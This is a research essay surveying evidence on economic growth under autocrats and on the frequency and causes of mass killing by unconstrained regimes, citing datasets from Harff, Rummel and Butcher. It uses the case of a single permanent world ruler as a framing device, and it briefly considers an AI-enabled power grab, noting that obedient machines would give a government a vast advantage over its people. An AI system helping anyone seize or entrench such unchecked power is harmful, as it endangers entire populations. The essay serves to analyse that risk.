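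All these comparisons rely on governments' own economic figures. Luis Martínez checked such figures against satellite data on lights at night, which generally get brighter as a country gets richer. He found that autocracies systematically overstate their growth, a finding noted in *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020). If every autocracy exaggerated by a quarter, true growth would average about 1.85% in institutionalized autocracies and 1.1% in personalist ones, so even the institutionalized ones would lag behind democracies. Blattman and colleagues used Martínez's approach to test whether personalist dictatorships look poor only because they underreport, and found no consistent evidence of this.

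### Why the spread matters

*Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen, 2018) finds that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, over both short and long periods. It uses data on more than 180 countries and other political units, going back as far as 1789. The economist Dani Rodrik made a similar point in 2000, calling life under an authoritarian regime "a riskier gamble" than life under a democracy.

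Rulers may be responsible for only a small part of that extra risk. In *Shrinking dictators*, Easterly and Pennings (2017) found that average growth during a leader's time in office was 1.5 times as variable for autocrats as for democratic leaders, but that much of the difference came from short-run noise and lasting differences between countries. Their 2020 paper estimated that leaders' own contributions to growth have a standard deviation of 1.35 percentage points a year in autocracies and 1.04 in established democracies, a difference that could be due to chance.

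Even so, a wide spread matters to people who get only one ruler. Suppose growth is always 2% under one system, while under another each ruler has an even chance of producing either 5% growth or a 1% decline. Average growth is the same. After fifty years, a country under the first system is 2.7 times as rich, while a country under the second is either more than 11 times as rich or 40% poorer, depending on its ruler. Across many countries, the second system produces the higher average income, a sixfold rise, but people under one permanent ruler get only the result he produces. If he ruled the whole world, they couldn't move to a luckier country.

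### Did the ruler make the difference?

Rulers often lose power because the economy is doing badly, so growth may change after they leave for reasons unrelated to their successors. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The state of the economy is unlikely to affect when such deaths happen.

They found 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 in countries with suitable data, and compared average growth in the years just before and just after each one. Growth is always erratic, but these changes were larger than those in the same countries at other times. The estimates imply that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, enough to make a country 16% richer after a decade than it would otherwise have been. The effect appeared in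 autocracies, especially those without parties or legislatures, but not in democracies.

This test can't show whether rulers did good or harm. If growth speeds up after a dictator dies, the dictator may have been unusually bad or his successor may be unusually good. Jones and Olken (2004) wrote in an earlier draft that growth seemed to improve after autocrats died, but the abstract of the final version doesn't repeat this. The contrast with democracies is also uncertain, since only 22 of the leaders were democratic. Easterly and Pennings report that other economists repeated the analysis in 2013 with a newer version of the same growth data and found the opposite, that leaders mattered in democracies but not in autocracies.

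Identifying which rulers were good is even harder. Easterly and Pennings adapted a method that researchers use to judge schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. Leaders' contributions to growth typically differ by about 1.5 percentage points a year, but growth in any single year varies by about 5 points for other reasons. Averaging over a six-year term reduces the typical error to about 2 points, which is still more than most leaders contribute. In simulations, treating each leader's average growth as their contribution produced larger errors than assuming that all leaders were equally good.

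Easterly and Pennings estimate each leader's contribution to growth by comparing him with others in the same region and with other leaders of the same country, then shrink the estimate towards zero to allow for luck. An extra percentage point of growth during a leader's time in office raises his estimated contribution by only 0.17 points on average.

Of the 646 leaders Easterly and Pennings could assess, only 44 made a contribution to growth clearly different from zero, 26 of them good and 18 bad. Eleven of the 26, including Hayato Ikeda, prime minister of Japan in the early 1960s, led established democracies. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, isn't among the 44, partly because China also grew fast under most of its other leaders. Easterly and Pennings acknowledge that this may be unfair to him. If his reforms caused the growth under his successors, that growth lowers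 his estimated contribution even though he was responsible for it.

Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, studied 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 to see whether successful dictators are more common than would be expected by chance. If no autocrat had any effect on growth, about 2.5% of them would look clearly good by chance and another 2.5% clearly bad. Rizio and Skali found that 3.3% looked good, which is not reliably more than chance, while 6.8% looked bad. Growth fell when the bad autocrats took over, but it was no faster in the first five or ten years under the supposedly good ones than it had been before. These rulers seem mostly to have taken over when the economy was already doing well.

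Rizio and Skali conclude that autocrats often damage growth but rarely improve it. This imbalance may arise partly because they compare autocrats with an international average. Growth under autocrats is about 0.8 percentage points lower on average, so more of them will fall into the bad group even if individual autocrats differ equally in both directions from the autocratic average. Easterly and Pennings compare leaders with their compatriots and neighbours, and find 15 clearly good leaders and 13 clearly bad ones outside established democracies. Luck also hides many real effects, so a few autocrats may have done a lot of good without showing up in either study.

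### Able and unable kings

Modern dictators get power partly through ability and partly because of what is happening in their countries, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Heirs to a throne get power by birth. Ottinger and Voigtländer's *History's Masters* uses this fact to study 339 European monarchs in 13 states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. Royals often married relatives without knowing that this could harm their children's health and intelligence, so inbreeding gave some countries abler monarchs than others somewhat at random.

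Ottinger and Voigtländer measure inbreeding with a standard coefficient, which is 6.25 for a child of first cousins and 25 for a child of siblings. Carlos II of Spain, who became king in 1665, scored 25.4. About half of that came from his parents being uncle and niece, and the rest from generations of earlier marriages between relatives. He couldn't talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under his rule. Carlos III, who inherited the throne in 1759, scored 3.9. He was a capable king who chose good ministers, and the country prospered.

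Across the whole sample, a ruler one standard deviation abler than average expanded his state's territory by 16% and its urban population by 14% during his reign. But a monarch's ability made almost no difference where parliaments or other bodies substantially limited his power. Ottinger and Voigtländer suggest that stronger parliaments may have protected northern Europe from the effects of inbreeding, which was especially common among its royal families.

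The biologist who graded the kings' ability knew how their countries had fared, so his grades may be biased. Inbreeding, which is calculated from family trees, isn't subject to this bias, and more inbred kings did worse by every measure. A more serious limitation is that an able king isn't necessarily a kind one. He can gain territory and urban population by capturing a neighbour's city without making anyone better off. However, abler kings also tended to improve law and order and general living conditions, and they got into fewer international wars.

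Parliaments may also have limited the good that gifted kings did, so the study is better evidence that constraints reduce a ruler's influence than that they improve the average result.

### Lee Kuan Yew

Lee was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. Income per person grew by 6.26% a year over the thirty years that Easterly and Pennings attribute to him, and they estimate that he personally contributed 2.11 percentage points of that growth. If that is right, Singaporeans ended up nearly twice as rich as they would have been under an average leader. The margin of error is large, so they could have ended up anywhere from about a fifth richer to almost three times as rich. Lee's government jailed some opponents for years without trial, but he is a strong candidate for a benevolent autocrat if that means one who leaves his subjects clearly better off.

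His freedom from ordinary politics may have helped. Rizio and Skali describe the political scientist Samuel Huntington's argument that voters resist investment that pays off only later, because it leaves them less to spend now. Democratic governments may also give in to businesses that lobby for protection from foreign competitors. A ruler who can ignore both groups can build ports and schools and keep trade open.

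But a long reign doesn't guarantee such policies. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for about as long as Lee ruled Singapore. He amassed about $5 billion, and in 1977 alone his relatives took $71 million from the national bank for themselves. Income per person fell by at least half during his rule. Olson's model predicts that a ruler who expects to stay in power will avoid ruining the people he taxes, but Mobutu either didn't expect to stay or didn't care whether he ruined them.

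Some of Singapore's success probably had little to do with Lee. The city had an excellent harbour on a major shipping route, and growth remained strong, though slower, under his successor Goh Chok Tong. Lee governed for so long that there are few other years to compare with his.

Lee also faced considerable constraints. Blattman and colleagues class Singapore under his People's Action Party as an institutionalized autocracy. Its elections were not fair, but people could vote against him. In 1984, his government gave the children of some university-educated mothers priority in school admissions to encourage educated women to have more children. The party's share of the vote fell by about 13 percentage points that December, and the government dropped the scheme the following year. Lee also needed foreign companies, which could have moved their factories elsewhere. He may have wanted to govern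 well anyway, but he also had selfish reasons to do so.

Park Chung Hee of South Korea is a better example of growth under one man's control. Easterly and Pennings credit him with adding 1.8 percentage points to annual growth over 19 years, and in 1972 he gave himself near-dictatorial powers. But Park needed a strong economy to arm his country against North Korea, and he depended on American support.

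### Autocracies that can remove a bad ruler

The economists Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu think that autocracies succeed when somebody can remove a ruler who performs badly. In their model, as summarized by Rizio and Skali, two groups compete for power and the ruler comes from one of them. The leading members of his group can dismiss him, but doing so gives the other group a chance to take over. If his own side could safely replace him, he has to govern well to keep his job. If he entrenches himself so that they can't remove him, that pressure disappears.

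Suppose the ruler's group gets 10 a year under a good leader, 4 under a bad one and nothing if the other group takes over. A replacement from their own side is equally likely to be good or bad, so he is worth 7 to them on average. They gain on average by dismissing a bad leader if the risk of losing power to the other group is below about 43%, because at that risk a replacement is worth 57% of 7, or about 4, the same as the bad leader. Above that, they do better to keep him.

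Being able to remove a ruler also changes the gamble between 5% growth and a 1% decline a year. If a country dismisses a bad ruler after five years and then gets a good one, after fifty years it will be about 8.5 times as rich as when it started, instead of 40% poorer. Variation among rulers can even benefit people who can remove the bad ones and keep the good ones.

China fits this account fairly well. Senior communists could not remove Mao even after his policies caused a terrible famine. After he died in 1976, they arrested his closest allies and pushed aside his chosen successor, and Deng's reforms began only after that. Blattman and colleagues add that Britain's industrial revolution and the rapid growth of Singapore and Thailand also took place where a party, an army or a legislature held some power. But these are selected examples, and an elite may keep a ruler who makes its members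 rich and everyone else poor.

If Besley and Kudamatsu are right, the best autocracies are poor evidence about a ruler nobody can remove. He might still govern well, but his subjects would be relying on his character and judgment.

### The king who gave up power

Jigme Singye Wangchuck became king of Bhutan in 1972, at sixteen. In 1998 he handed the daily work of government to a cabinet and had the national assembly adopt a procedure for removing a king by a two-thirds vote. He later ordered the drafting of a democratic constitution, and abdicated in favour of his son in 2006. Bhutan held its first elections for a national assembly in 2008, although many people had said they preferred royal rule. The king argued that a country shouldn't depend on one man who held power by birth rather than merit.

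This is hard to explain with models in which rulers want only money and office, because no revolt forced him to give up power. He may have acted partly out of prudence. The neighbouring kingdom of Sikkim had lost its monarchy and its independence in 1975, and Nepal's king was losing power when Wangchuck abdicated. But a ruler who cared only about staying in office would hardly have asked for a way to be removed. His example shows that some people with great power will choose to limit it, though one case isn't enough to tell how common they are.

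Wangchuck was a benevolent autocrat to most of his subjects, but his government had stripped many Nepali-speaking residents of their citizenship. In the early 1990s, around 100,000 of them fled or had to leave, and most spent many years in refugee camps in Nepal.

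## How often unconstrained regimes commit mass killing

Between 1946 and 2010, roughly 14% to 25% of autocratic regimes killed at least a thousand people in a campaign against a particular group. Nobody seems to have published the figure for personalist dictatorships alone. A few rulers caused most of the deaths, and in one major dataset Mao accounts for about two thirds of them. The main datasets on mass killing count only deaths, so they omit Bhutan's expulsion of Nepali speakers.

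### Four ways of counting

Mass killing is the intentional killing of large numbers of noncombatants, but researchers disagree about how large the number has to be and whether the killers must be trying to destroy a group. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel tried to count everyone governments murdered in the twentieth century, and called these deaths "democide". Barbara Harff counts only genocide and "politicide", her word for destroying a group because of its politics or social position. Jay Ulfelder and Benjamin Valentino count mass killings by states, whatever the state's ultimate aim. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) presents the newest of the four datasets.

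| Term | Which deaths count | Smallest case | Who the killers can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democide (Rummel) | Any intentional killing of unarmed people, including by deadly forced labour or deliberate famine | No minimum | Governments, and rebels who govern territory |
| Genocide and politicide (Harff) | Killing meant to destroy a communal or political group, at least in part | A substantial part of the group | Governments, or either side in a civil war |
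| State-led mass killing (Ulfelder and Valentino) | Deliberate killing of noncombatants from a particular group | 1,000 deaths | Governments |
| Targeted mass killing (Butcher and colleagues) | Direct killing meant to destroy a group or make it fear for its survival | 25 deaths in a year | Any organized armed force |

The choice of definition can change a country's death toll by millions. In *The Comparative Analysis of Mass Atrocities and Genocide* (2017), Harff counts about 5.5 million victims of the Nazi genocide, people killed because of their ethnic, religious or national group. That count leaves out political opponents and the Soviet prisoners of war whom the Nazis starved. Rummel included them and arrived at 20.9 million deaths. He classed 16.3 million of those as genocide, about three times Harff's count under the same term.

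In her dataset, Harff infers the killers' intent largely from the results. She counts violence that lasts more than six months and kills a substantial part of the targeted group. This excludes campaigns that someone stopped early, and the Libyan government's attacks on its opponents in 2011 may have been one of these. Butcher and colleagues instead look for public threats and for preparations such as separating people by identity, so they can include Libya, although they list only 168 deaths there.

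The original Targeted Mass Killing dataset lists 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017. In 85 of them, the perpetrators killed at least 1,000 people and there is evidence of threats or preparations, which is one possible threshold for genocide or politicide. From 1955 on, 72 episodes meet that threshold, compared with 44 in Harff's data. A newer version, available from the Australian National University's page *About the Targeted Mass Killing dataset*, continues to 2022.

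The datasets also disagree about how long killings last. Harff classifies all of Sudan's first civil war, from 1956 to 1972, as a genocide. Butcher and colleagues found evidence of only two massacres that met their criteria, both in 1965. Counting years of killing therefore gives Sudan a much worse record in Harff's data, so it is safer to count how often killings begin.

### Rummel's estimates

Rummel's best-known figure is 169 million deaths between 1900 and 1986. He later raised it to 262 million, partly because he increased his estimate for colonial rule and partly because he decided that the famine under Mao was intentional. Since such revisions can add more than 90 million deaths, the total is too imprecise for most purposes.

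In a 1996 review of Rummel's work, Harff complained that he almost always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. She also thought "democide" was too broad a category to explain, because governments have different reasons for bombing a town, starving prisoners and exterminating a minority. She has since become more sympathetic. Few killers keep accurate records, and Rummel published the range of estimates for each case before adding up averages or medians.

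She also lowered her own figures for deaths in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, who ruled from 1975 to 1979. She first used estimates of 1.9 to 3 million, but revised them after reading a CIA population study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million, though many other researchers estimate between 1.5 and 2 million. Rummel attributed nearly 3.2 million Cambodian deaths to democide, but his count covers twenty years and several governments.

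Rummel's rankings of regimes are probably more reliable than his totals. If all his estimates were twice the true number, the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany would still be near the top. But if he accepted high estimates more readily for communist governments than for others, his comparison between types of regime would be wrong too.

### Does the type of regime matter?

Rummel adapted Acton's dictum to conclude that "power kills, and absolute power kills absolutely". The economist Anke Hoeffler reviews his 1995 statistical study, among others, in *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (2016). Rummel found that domestic rebellion, war and a lack of democracy largely explained democide, while income and education did not. But he concentrated on regimes that had committed democide, so his results are better evidence about how many people such regimes kill than about which regimes start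 killing.

Harff objects that some very harsh governments kill relatively few people. Her examples are Saudi Arabia, where state executions number only in the hundreds, and Uzbekistan. Uzbekistan is a doubtful example, since Butcher and colleagues list about 1,000 deaths in a government massacre there in 2005. Elected governments can also kill many people. Sri Lanka's government killed between 13,000 and 30,000 suspected supporters of an armed rebellion in 1989 and 1990.

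Still, Harff agrees that autocracy makes killing more likely. Her 2003 study, *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, examined countries that had suffered a civil war, a violent change of regime or a similar breakdown. Other things being equal, genocide or politicide was three and a half times as likely to follow in autocracies as in democracies. Her full model, which uses six risk factors, correctly identified 74% of the episodes after the fact.

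Other studies give a less clear answer. Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat (2006) used data going back to 1820 and found that mass killings were less common and smaller in democracies and in rich countries. Hoeffler points out that the two are hard to separate because democracies tend to be richer. Once Easterly and his colleagues controlled for income, being a democracy no longer made a statistically significant difference. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) found no robust relationship between democracy and mass killing. Valentino and two colleagues examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found that democracy had only a small effect on mass killings of more than 50,000 people.

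Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of dataset. In *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949-87*, Wayman and Tago (2010) ran the same analysis on Rummel's data and on Harff's. Butcher and colleagues later reproduced their results and repeated the analysis on their own data. The table shows how likely mass killing was to begin under each type of regime compared with other countries, so a value of 2 would mean twice as likely.

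| Type of regime | Democide | Genocide and politicide | Targeted mass killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Autocracy | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Communist | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Only the figures for democide are clearly different from 1. Wayman and Tago think this is because autocracies, especially communist ones, are more likely to kill indiscriminately than to single out a group. This explains the communist figures well, since they differ greatly, but it is less convincing for democracies, whose figures of 0.5 and 0.6 are nearly the same. The second is just less certain, because it comes from 33 outbreaks of killing rather than 83.

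The third column also mixes killings by governments with killings by rebels and militias. Butcher and colleagues separate them, using data up to 2016. Governments in electoral democracies were about a quarter as likely to begin a targeted mass killing as governments in closed autocracies, which don't hold contested elections for their rulers. Governments in liberal democracies apparently never began one. But rebels and militias were more than nine times as likely to begin one in an electoral democracy as in a closed autocracy. Butcher and colleagues write that regime type has no significant association with killing by governments, but their figures support this only for the two kinds of autocracy, where governments that held unfair elections were about as likely to kill as those that held no contested elections.

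Elections may do less to prevent mass killing than limits on the ruler's power do. In *From Repression to Genocide*, Gates and Aydin (2008) describe an earlier study in which they separated three things that most measures of democracy combine: how many people take part in politics, how leaders gain power, and what limits that power. The limits were particularly effective at reducing mass killing. Mass participation without them made governments more likely to target their own civilians.

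This is the most direct evidence that unconstrained rulers are more likely to commit mass killing, but it doesn't prove that removing constraints causes the killing. A rebellion, for example, may lead a ruler both to shut down the courts and to massacre civilians.

### A rough base rate

No published table seems to show what share of personalist regimes have committed mass killing. Working it out would require matching a list of regimes with a list of killings. The result would also depend on how personal rule is measured, since different measures rate even Mao differently.

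Published counts allow a rough estimate of how often autocracies in general commit mass killing. The 280 regimes in Geddes and colleagues' data ruled for a total of 4,587 years between 1946 and 2010. Over the same period, Butcher and colleagues list about 70 episodes in which a government killed at least 1,000 people. That is about 1.5 new episodes for every 100 years of autocratic rule.

Those 70 episodes took place in about 40 countries. If each country had only one regime that killed on this scale, about 40 of the 280 regimes did so, or 14%. If a different regime was responsible for every episode, 70 did, or 25%. The true figure should be in between, because Saddam Hussein's government was responsible for all three of Iraq's episodes, while Rwanda's three happened under different regimes.

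These estimates are slightly too high because a few of the governments were democracies, such as India's in 1984. They also exclude killings before 1946. The only episode listed inside the Soviet Union killed 800 people in 1956, so this calculation doesn't count the Soviet regime as having killed a thousand of its own people. The list does attribute 500,000 deaths in Afghanistan from 1979 to the Soviet and Afghan governments together.

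The estimates are for regimes, and a regime can have several rulers. *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (Kim 2016) comes closest to giving a rate for individual leaders. It uses Harff's definition and data on 162 countries from 1955 to 2004. A leader counts as revolutionary if he came to power by leading an irregular overthrow of the old government and his government then made dramatic changes in at least three of seven areas, such as property ownership and the official ideology. Lenin and Stalin qualify, but Khrushchev doesn't.

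The data include 85 revolutionary leaders, who ruled for a combined 839 years. They began 18 of the 41 genocides and politicides in the data, a rate of 2.1 per 100 years of rule. At most 18 of the leaders (21%) began one, or fewer if any leader began more than one.

The yearly rates also give a rough idea of the risk from a ruler who stays in power for thirty years. If he has a 2% chance of beginning a genocide or politicide each year, the chance that he begins at least one is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

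| How the leader came to power | New episodes per 100 years | Chance of at least one in thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Revolution | About 2 | 45% |
| Coup or other irregular means | 0.8 | 21% |
| Regular means | 0.3 | 9% |

The last row includes elected leaders, so it isn't an estimate for dictators who took office peacefully. The last column also assumes the risk is the same every year, which is unlikely. Rulers who survive for thirty years may be safer than others, or more ruthless. But Kim found that revolutionary leaders were still unusually likely to begin mass killing after ten to twenty-five years in power, so the danger continues well after the chaos that follows a revolution.

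### The typical ruler and the average death toll

The typical dictator has never committed mass killing on this scale, but the worst have killed so many people that the average death toll is very high. Butcher and colleagues give death tolls for 200 of their 201 episodes, with a median of about 1,500 and a mean of about 100,000.

The tolls add up to about 20.2 million deaths. Five episodes in China between 1947 and the Cultural Revolution, all under Mao, account for 13.5 million of them, or 67%. Adding the Khmer Rouge's 1.2 million victims and the 800,000 in Rwanda raises the share to 77%. In Rummel's data on most of the twentieth century, the Soviet Union, China and Nazi Germany account for about three quarters of the deaths.

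The Chinese figures are very rough. The dataset gives 3.5 million deaths for each of the first two episodes and 2.5 million for each of the next two, which look like larger estimates divided in half. Butcher and colleagues also warn that death counts in sources on the Cold War can include deaths from hunger and disease. But even if the Chinese total were halved, it would still be about half of all deaths on the list.

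*How very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett 2021) counts 43 atrocities since 1945 in which governments or other groups killed at least 50,000 civilians, so killing on this scale is not limited to a few famous dictators.

The share of rulers who commit mass killing is useful for estimating whether a particular dictator will do so, and it suggests that he probably won't. But it is a poor guide to how many lives would be lost if more dictators came to power, which depends on the average number of deaths per dictator. Suppose that out of 100 dictators, 80 kill nobody, 19 kill 10,000 people each and one kills 20 million. The average is about 200,000 deaths per dictator, even though 99 of them kill far fewer. Keeping the worst one from power would save more than a hundred times as many lives as keeping out the other 19 killers combined.

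Neither number measures how much danger a ruler's subjects are in, because death tolls also depend on how many people he rules. The Khmer Rouge killed about 17% of Cambodia's roughly seven million people, even on the lower estimate of 1.2 million. Mao's 13.5 million victims were less than 3% of China's population. The toll of 50,000 listed for Equatorial Guinea's dictator Francisco Macías Nguema barely affects the average, but it would be about one in six of the country's people.

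If one person permanently ruled the whole world, there would be no milder rulers elsewhere to bring down the average share of people killed. The base rate suggests that this ruler might well never commit mass killing. But if he killed the same share of his subjects as the Khmer Rouge did, about 1.4 billion people would die.

### Current forecasts

The Early Warning Project, run by researchers at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, estimates which countries are likely to have a new mass killing. It defines a mass killing as the deliberate killing of at least 1,000 noncombatants within a year because they belong to a particular group. The killers can be a government or any other armed group in the country.

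The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025) ranks Myanmar first, followed by Chad, Sudan, India and Burkina Faso. Russia is 22nd and China 27th. According to the Indian news site The Wire, the project gives India a 7.5% chance of a new mass killing by the end of 2026, the highest for any country without one already under way.

One or two countries worldwide have usually had a new episode each year. Since the project covers 168 countries, a country's average chance over two years is about 1.2% to 2.4%, which makes India's risk three to six times the average.

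The model identifies countries that resemble past cases in the year or two before a mass killing began. It compares them on more than 30 factors, including population, recent coup attempts, deaths in battle and restrictions on civil liberties. The project warns that these factors don't necessarily cause killings. A large population, for example, raises a country's predicted risk but doesn't make people kill.

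The model ranks countries by how closely they resemble places where mass killings have usually begun, not by how unconstrained their rulers are. India, which holds competitive national elections, ranks fourth, while North Korea and Turkmenistan are not in the top 30. A small country with no rebels and no recent coups does not look much like those places, so the model would probably give little warning if a secure dictator there decided to kill large numbers of people.

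## Why regimes commit mass killing

Governments have usually committed mass killing during civil wars or when they feared losing power. A ruler with no enemies left would not have those reasons to kill. But some regimes have killed people who were no danger to them, and others let millions starve under policies they could have changed. A ruler might do either even if he were safe.

### Killing to win a civil war

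About 93% of mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 happened during periods of civil war, according to figures that Hoeffler cites. But most civil wars do not lead to mass killing. *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* covers 126 internal wars and regime collapses, and genocide or politicide began during only 35 of them (28%). Killing can also make a war worse. In Guatemala, for example, the rebels had little support until the government's indiscriminate attacks on the Maya led more people to back the rebellion (Cederman 2020).

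The best-known explanation of mass killing in wartime starts from Mao's remark that guerrillas live among the people as fish live in the sea. Guerrillas get food, shelter and information from civilians, and an army often can't find them, so it may try to "drain the sea" by killing the civilians or driving them out. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) tested this explanation on 147 wars. Mass killing was more likely in guerrilla wars than in others, particularly when many local people actively helped the guerrillas or when the guerrillas were a serious military threat.

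Later studies disagree about which kind of civil war is worse for civilians. *Varieties of civil war and mass killing* (Krcmaric 2018) used newer data and found that mass killing was more likely to begin in conventional civil wars, in which armies fight each other openly. Krcmaric points out that a government fighting guerrillas has good reason to protect civilians, because it wants their support. *Does Warfare Matter* (Balcells and Kalyvas 2014) had found more violence against civilians in guerrilla wars. The dispute matters little for a ruler with no enemies, who would not be fighting either kind of war.

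Some governments have won wars by killing indiscriminately. Downes's *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* studies the Second Anglo-Boer War of 1899 to 1902, in which the British burned farms and moved civilians into camps. Tens of thousands died in the camps, mostly of disease, and the Boer guerrillas surrendered.

But killing that begins after a civil war has ended tends to backfire. Marginal Revolution's *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal* (2018) describes research by Uzonyi and Hanania on civil wars between 1946 and 2006. They found that peace lasted longer when the government had committed mass killing during the war, but that fighting resumed sooner when the killing began afterwards. They argue that killing after the war gives people new grievances without making them less able to fight. An ordinary victor therefore has a selfish reason to stop killing when the war ends, but a ruler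 whom nobody could fight would not, because his subjects' grievances could not hurt him.

### What sets off the killing

In *Triggers for Mass Killing*, Valentino (2016) looked for the event that set off each of the 32 government mass killings that began between 1990 and 2013. He included killings of at least 1,000 noncombatants within the government's own country.

| Main trigger | Mass killings |
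|---|---|
| Large protests, strikes or riots | 8 |
| A first major attack or a coup attempt | 8 |
| A new leader or government | 6 |
| The rise or political success of an opposition movement | 4 |
| Heavier attacks by existing rebels | 2 |
| A military defeat for the rebels | 1 |
| No trigger that met his criteria | 3 |

In 22 of the 32 cases, the government was responding to a challenge. Valentino also thought that a sudden increase in a government's military power might set off killing by making it easier, but he found no case where that happened. This is somewhat reassuring about AI, because it suggests that governments don't usually start killing people just because they have become able to.

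This is only mildly reassuring, because an army of obedient machines would give a government a far greater advantage over its people than any of these governments gained. Valentino also mainly looked for events outside the government's control, so he was more likely to find threats than a ruler's private decisions. His cases begin in 1990, so they exclude the killings under Stalin, Mao and the Khmer Rouge.

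The six killings that followed a change of leader suggest that the period just after a takeover is dangerous. A new leader had come to power in the year before 44% of the killings. For comparison, Valentino checked the year five years before each killing, and a new leader had come to power in only 9% of those years. A new ruler may want revenge for old grievances, or may have a plan for society that his predecessor did not share.

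Krain's *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* (1997) argues that the openings created by political upheaval matter more than how concentrated power is. He found that involvement in civil war was the most consistent predictor of genocide and politicide. Other upheavals, such as decolonization and unconstitutional changes of government, also made some difference, especially in combination.

This does not show that concentrated power is harmless. Suppose a dictator rules alone for 30 years and begins a massacre in his twelfth year, when a revolt breaks out. His power was just as concentrated in the other 29 years, so it can't explain the timing, and a statistical model will attribute the massacre mostly to the revolt. But a parliament with the power to stop him might have prevented it.

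A crisis may lead rulers to kill because it frightens them, or because it lets them do what others would normally prevent. A secure ruler wouldn't have the fear but would always have the opportunity. Statistics on past killings can't easily separate the two explanations, since a crisis usually brings both fear and opportunity.

Harff's 2003 study can't settle this either, because it includes only countries already in crisis. Of the genocides and politicides she identified, just the one in Syria in 1981 and 1982 fell outside the periods of crisis in her data, and she reclassified it as part of a revolutionary war. So there is almost no evidence on how often rulers of calm countries begin genocides, except that it is rare.

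Harff also found that the odds of genocide were more than three times as high in countries that had already had one, perhaps because officials get used to killing. If so, a ruler who killed people on his way to absolute power might be more likely to commit mass killing once he had it. But Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned*, noticed that Harff's data on countries that had a genocide came from the year before it started, while her data on the other countries came from around the start of their crises. When he used data from the year before each crisis began for all the countries, the apparent effect of an earlier genocide shrank so much that it could easily have been chance.

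### Killing civilians to defeat rivals

Van der Maat (2020) argues in *Genocidal Consolidation* that leaders sometimes kill civilians to defeat rivals inside their own regime, which could explain massacres in places with no guerrillas to fight. Attacking a powerful general directly may provoke a coup, but a leader can weaken him by starting a massacre of other people.

Rwanda is van der Maat's main example. In early 1994, its Hutu-led government had agreed to share power with the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mostly Tutsi rebel army. Hutu leaders had split into reformers and hardliners. On 6 April, somebody shot down the president's plane, and the hardliners began killing Tutsi civilians and Hutu reformers. In van der Maat's account, they took control in five overlapping stages:

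1. The rivalry became deadly. Reformers briefly led the army, and for three days it exchanged fire with the hardliners' Presidential Guard in and around the capital.
2. The hardliners relied on a force that the reformers did not control. This was the Interahamwe, a group of militias that recruited among the poor and let them profit from the violence. They were no match for an army but could terrorize civilians.
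3. The militias made the killing look popular. They killed in daylight, made Hutus whom they met on the way join them, and forced people who had protected Tutsis to kill them or die themselves. People who privately hated the massacre seemed to support it.
4. Local officials had to help, stand aside or resist, which revealed whose side they were on. Some in reformist areas organized resistance, but militias arrived from neighbouring districts, and most of these officials gave in, fled or died.
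5. The hardliners then removed the reformist generals and regional governors, who had lost their supporters.

All this took about two weeks. It worked partly because the reformers' supporters could save themselves by doing nothing, whereas a direct attack on the reformers would have united those supporters. The hardliners lost the war to the Tutsi rebels in July, after killing more than half a million Tutsis.

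The political scientist Scott Straus explains the same genocide as a desperate attempt to win the war. Van der Maat replies that much of the killing happened in areas the government controlled, where it could have identified actual rebel supporters. But the rebels were advancing, and frightened leaders may have believed that every Tutsi would help the rebels. The hardliners had enemies inside and outside the regime, so it is hard to say how much each threat contributed.

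The genocide also required relatively few willing killers. Hoeffler cites an estimate that about 10% of the perpetrators caused 83% of the deaths. Kalyvas (2016) attributes to Valentino the similar view that small groups do most mass killing while the rest of the population stays out of it. So rulers have not needed most people to be willing to kill for them, as long as most people did not interfere.

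### Testing the rivalry explanation

Van der Maat lists 31 campaigns of mass violence since 1945 that killed at least 10,000 people in a year. In 12 of them, the regime killed people in areas it already controlled. He estimates that those 12 campaigns killed between 8 and 11 million people, compared with fewer than 4 million battle deaths in wars between states.

He tested his explanation by treating coups, failed coups and rumours of coups as signs of rivalry within a regime's leadership. His data cover non-democratic countries from 1950 to 2004, along with the start of Mao's rule.

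| Signs of rivalry in the past year? | Years of rule in the data | Times this kind of killing began | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 292 | 6 | 2.05% |
| No | 2,272 | 6 | 0.26% |

Mass killing of this kind was about eight times as likely to begin when there were signs of rivalry. Killing in guerrilla wars had no such clear link to rivalry once other differences were taken into account.

He also found that leaders purged powerful rivals in half of the years during this killing, compared with 13% of other years. The same leaders purged rivals in only 3.5% of the years when they weren't committing mass killing, so they don't seem to have purged people constantly. In the five years after they began the killing, they were less likely to die violently or go to prison than leaders in similar positions who didn't kill.

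These results rest on very few cases. The comparison of leaders' fates includes only ten who began such killing. No sign of a coup preceded half of the 12 campaigns. Van der Maat points to factional struggles in several of those, but one can probably find a faction in any dictatorship. He also counts all mass killing outside guerrilla war as this type, so his estimate of 8 to 11 million deaths may include killing that had nothing to do with rivals.

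Rivalry alone is not enough to cause mass killing, since no mass killing began in about 98% of the years with signs of rivalry. *Genocidal Consolidation Web Appendix* lists 19 leaders, including Nikita Khrushchev in 1955, who were in similarly risky positions but did not begin this kind of killing.

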